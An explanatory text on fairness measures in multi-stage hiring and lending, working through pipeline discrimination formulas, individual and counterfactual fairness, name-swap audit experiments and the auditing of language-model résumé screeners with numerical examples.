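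Roy and colleagues propose a measure that carries earlier discrimination forward. With women as the disadvantaged group, the discrimination at stage T is

F(T) = P(ŷ = + at stage T | men) / P(ŷ = + at stage T | women) − 1 / [(1 + F(0)) × … × (1 + F(T − 1))]

When earlier stages favoured men, the last term lowers the ratio that counts as fair. F(0) stands for historical bias, an outside input, and is zero in the example, which has three stages. At the CV review 80% of men and 50% of women pass, and at the assessment men and women pass at the same rate.

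| Stage | Men's rate ÷ women's | Ratio that counts as fair | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV review | 1.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Assessment | 1 | 1/1.6 = 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Interview | To be decided | 1/(1.6 × 1.375) = 0.455 | 0 if women pass 2.2 times as often as men |

Roy and colleagues round the last figure to about 2. Both figures are higher than equal hiring requires. Of 100 men and 100 women who apply, 40 men and 25 women reach the interview if the assessment passes half of each group that takes it. If the employer hires 40% of these men, it hires 16. To hire 16 women, it must accept 64% of them, which is 1.6 times the men's rate. At 2.2 times the men's rate, it would hire 22 women.

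The formula overshoots because it counts the CV review twice, once directly and once through the assessment. The assessment's score of 0.375 is above zero only because the assessment did not offset the disparity from the CV review. If it had fully offset that disparity by passing women at 1.6 times the men's rate, equal numbers of men and women would have reached the interview, but the formula would still have required the interviewers to favour women by a factor of 1.6.

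Multiplying the ratios of the stages avoids this. The product 1.6 × 1 × (1/1.6) equals one, so the last stage needs a factor of 1.6. This is closer to the method in *Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Kitchen and colleagues, 2017), which Roy and colleagues build on. *Fair Pipelines* shows that when each stage raises a minority's true positive rate by some factor, the factors multiply. In its example, 90 people from a majority and 10 from a minority apply, and the employer interviews 20 and hires 2. Tripling the minority's relative chance at either the interview stage or the hiring stage raises the expected number of minority hires from 0.2 to 0.5.

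The proof assumes that the first stage is fair to people who would do the job well, but an employer may instead check that it is fair to people with good CVs. Someone who would do the job well may have a poor CV because nobody helped them write it. Each stage can then be fair by its own standard while the whole process is unfair.

Later stages also can't always repair unfairness in earlier ones. If only 50 of 100 women pass the CV review and the employer hires 60 of the 100 men, even hiring all 50 women would leave the hiring rates unequal. Bower and colleagues conclude that employers need to get the first stage right.

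Measuring only final outcomes can hide disparities earlier in the process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) audits seven stages of hiring at Barcelona Activa, a public employment agency that uses another company's software to search for and shortlist candidates. Final outcomes for men and women were statistically indistinguishable, but earlier stages showed substantial disparities. The gap in shortlisting was 6.5 points in 2017 and 1.3 points in 2022. The agency did not have access to key information about how the software matched candidates to jobs.

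### Two similar people

Equal group averages allow a lender to treat two similar people very differently. Dwork and colleagues instead put a condition on every pair of people x and x′:

|P(ŷ = + | x) − P(ŷ = + | x′)| ≤ d(x, x′)

Here d measures how different two people are for the purpose of the decision, from 0 (alike) to 1 (very different). The classifier gives each person a probability of acceptance, and the condition limits how far apart two people's probabilities may be.

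An ordinary cut-off breaks this rule. Suppose d is five times the difference between two applicants' probabilities of repaying, capped at 1. Applicants at 0.49 and 0.51 are then 0.1 apart, so their chances of a loan may differ by at most 10 points, but a cut-off of 0.5 rejects the first and accepts the second. A lender could comply by refusing everyone below 0.4, accepting everyone above 0.6, and holding a lottery in between, with the chance of a loan rising steadily from 0 to 1.

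Individual fairness doesn't guarantee equal selection rates. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap in selection rates an individually fair rule can produce between two groups equals their Earthmover distance, the least average distance that members of one group would have to move to match the other. Suppose the distance d between two applicants is 0 if they have the same true label and 1 otherwise. A quarter of the lender's women would have to move to match the men, so an individually fair rule can have a gap of up to 25 points, which is the gap under perfect prediction.

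Forcing the gap to zero can make the classifier useless. Dwork and colleagues describe a population in which a tenth of the people belong to a minority. Nine tenths of the minority have poor credit, and an equal number of people from the majority do too. A lender wants to show its better loan offer to people with good credit. Let everyone with poor credit see the offer with probability a, and everyone with good credit with probability b. Equal rates for the two groups require

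0.9a + 0.1b = 0.1a + 0.9b

so a equals b, and credit no longer affects who sees the offer. The alternative they develop guarantees equal rates and treats similar people as similarly as that allows.

Dwork and colleagues call choosing d one of the most challenging aspects of their framework, and suggest that a regulator could impose the similarity measure or a civil rights organisation could propose it. For example, a woman with a career break and a man without one may be alike in everything else. The rule that refuses everyone with a career break may be fair if d counts the break as a relevant difference, but is unfair if it does not. The lender's 1,000 applicants form 499,500 pairs, and d must assign a distance to each.

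Ignoring group membership doesn't make it easier to judge who is similar. Dwork and colleagues describe a minority whose most talented students go into engineering, while the majority's go into finance. An employer that looks for talent among finance students will pick the wrong people from the minority, even if it hires from both groups at the same rate. To compare students correctly, the employer has to know which group each one comes from.

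The argument for the definition is that it makes the disagreement public. Lenders and universities already rank people by similarity, using credit scores and admissions formulas. Dwork and colleagues want them to publish these measures so that others can challenge them.

### What caused the gap?

A gap in selection rates does not show what caused it, and sex can affect a model's decisions even when there is no gap. Ferrara notes that a model can favour women on one feature and disfavour them on another, so that the two effects cancel.

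Counterfactual fairness, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a definition in terms of causes. Write ŷ(g) for the prediction a person would get as a member of group g, with everything that follows from membership changed as well. A classifier is counterfactually fair if, for every person,

P(ŷ(g) = + | u, s) = P(ŷ(ḡ) = + | u, s)

Nobody can observe the same applicant as both a woman and a man, so the auditor needs a causal model, a set of assumptions about what influences what. Different assumptions can give opposite verdicts on the same data. The career-break rule refuses 240 of the 400 women and 60 of the 600 men. Here are two possible stories behind those numbers:

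- Women have more career breaks because families expect them to look after children. If the women had been men, about 10% of them, or 40, would have had a break. Between 200 and 240 of the refused women would then have got a loan, so the rule is unfair.
- Sex has no effect on career breaks, but the lender advertised to women returning to work, so many of them applied. As men, the same people would have had the same breaks, and the rule is fair to every one of them.

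The records of sex, breaks and decisions are consistent with both explanations, so the auditor needs evidence from outside the table to choose between them. She also has to decide what counts as part of being a woman, the same difficulty that arose over whether a column can record race.

Experiments can avoid the causal model by changing one thing at random. *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness* (2026) uses data from an experiment in which employers received invented résumés with randomly assigned names. Employers called back 9.65% of the résumés with white-sounding names and 6.45% of those with Black-sounding names. Because of the random assignment, differences in qualifications are not a plausible explanation for the gap.

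But the experiment measures only how employers react to a name. If an auditor sent the lender paired applications that differed only in a man's or a woman's name, the career-break rule would give both applications in each pair the same result, and she would find no gap. Name experiments therefore detect direct discrimination well but indirect discrimination poorly.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) estimates how much the features that stand in for a protected attribute change each person's score. On the Adult data, these features raised men's scores by 7.5 points on average and lowered women's by 8. The paper treats the resulting 15.4-point gap as evidence that the individual estimates are faithful, because it is close to the 17-point gap in selection rates. Comparing averages is a useful check, but it can't confirm the estimate for any one person.

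### When a language model reads the application

Some employers now give applications to a language model, which reads the text directly instead of a table with separate columns for U and S. An applicant's sex may show in a name, a pronoun or membership of a women's chess club, so there is no single column to delete. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites an older case of the same problem, an internal Amazon recruiting tool that learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's". Employers also usually buy the model ready-made, so they have no training step in which to impose a fairness limit, and they may have no labelled records.

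The group measures still work, because they require only groups and decisions. An auditor can write applications, submit each one under names associated with different groups, and compare how often the model recommends each group. Tolerances and confidence intervals apply as before. She can also partly avoid the problem of biased labels by writing some applications that clearly meet the job's requirements and others that clearly don't.

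The second kind of application matters because a useless tool can look fair. A model that recommends résumés at random satisfies both statistical parity and equalised odds. People Managing People's *Your AI Won’t Show Up for the Deposition* describes an audit of eight commercial AI résumé-screening platforms, with about 4,000 trials in which only the candidate's name changed. Several platforms with a reputation for neutrality gave balanced results because they could not meaningfully distinguish qualified from unqualified candidates. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) calls this the "Illusion of Neutrality".

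An AI hiring tool can also pass an audit overall while systematically screening out Black and Asian candidates for specific roles, according to a 2026 Stanford study of 4 million job applications reported in HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*. An auditor who splits applicants by race and sex would not see this without also splitting them by job, which is not a protected attribute.

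Even a careful audit covers only the model it tested. When an employer uses a language model, the provider can replace that model without the employer changing anything, and *Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) treats fairness audits of such models as evidence that expires.
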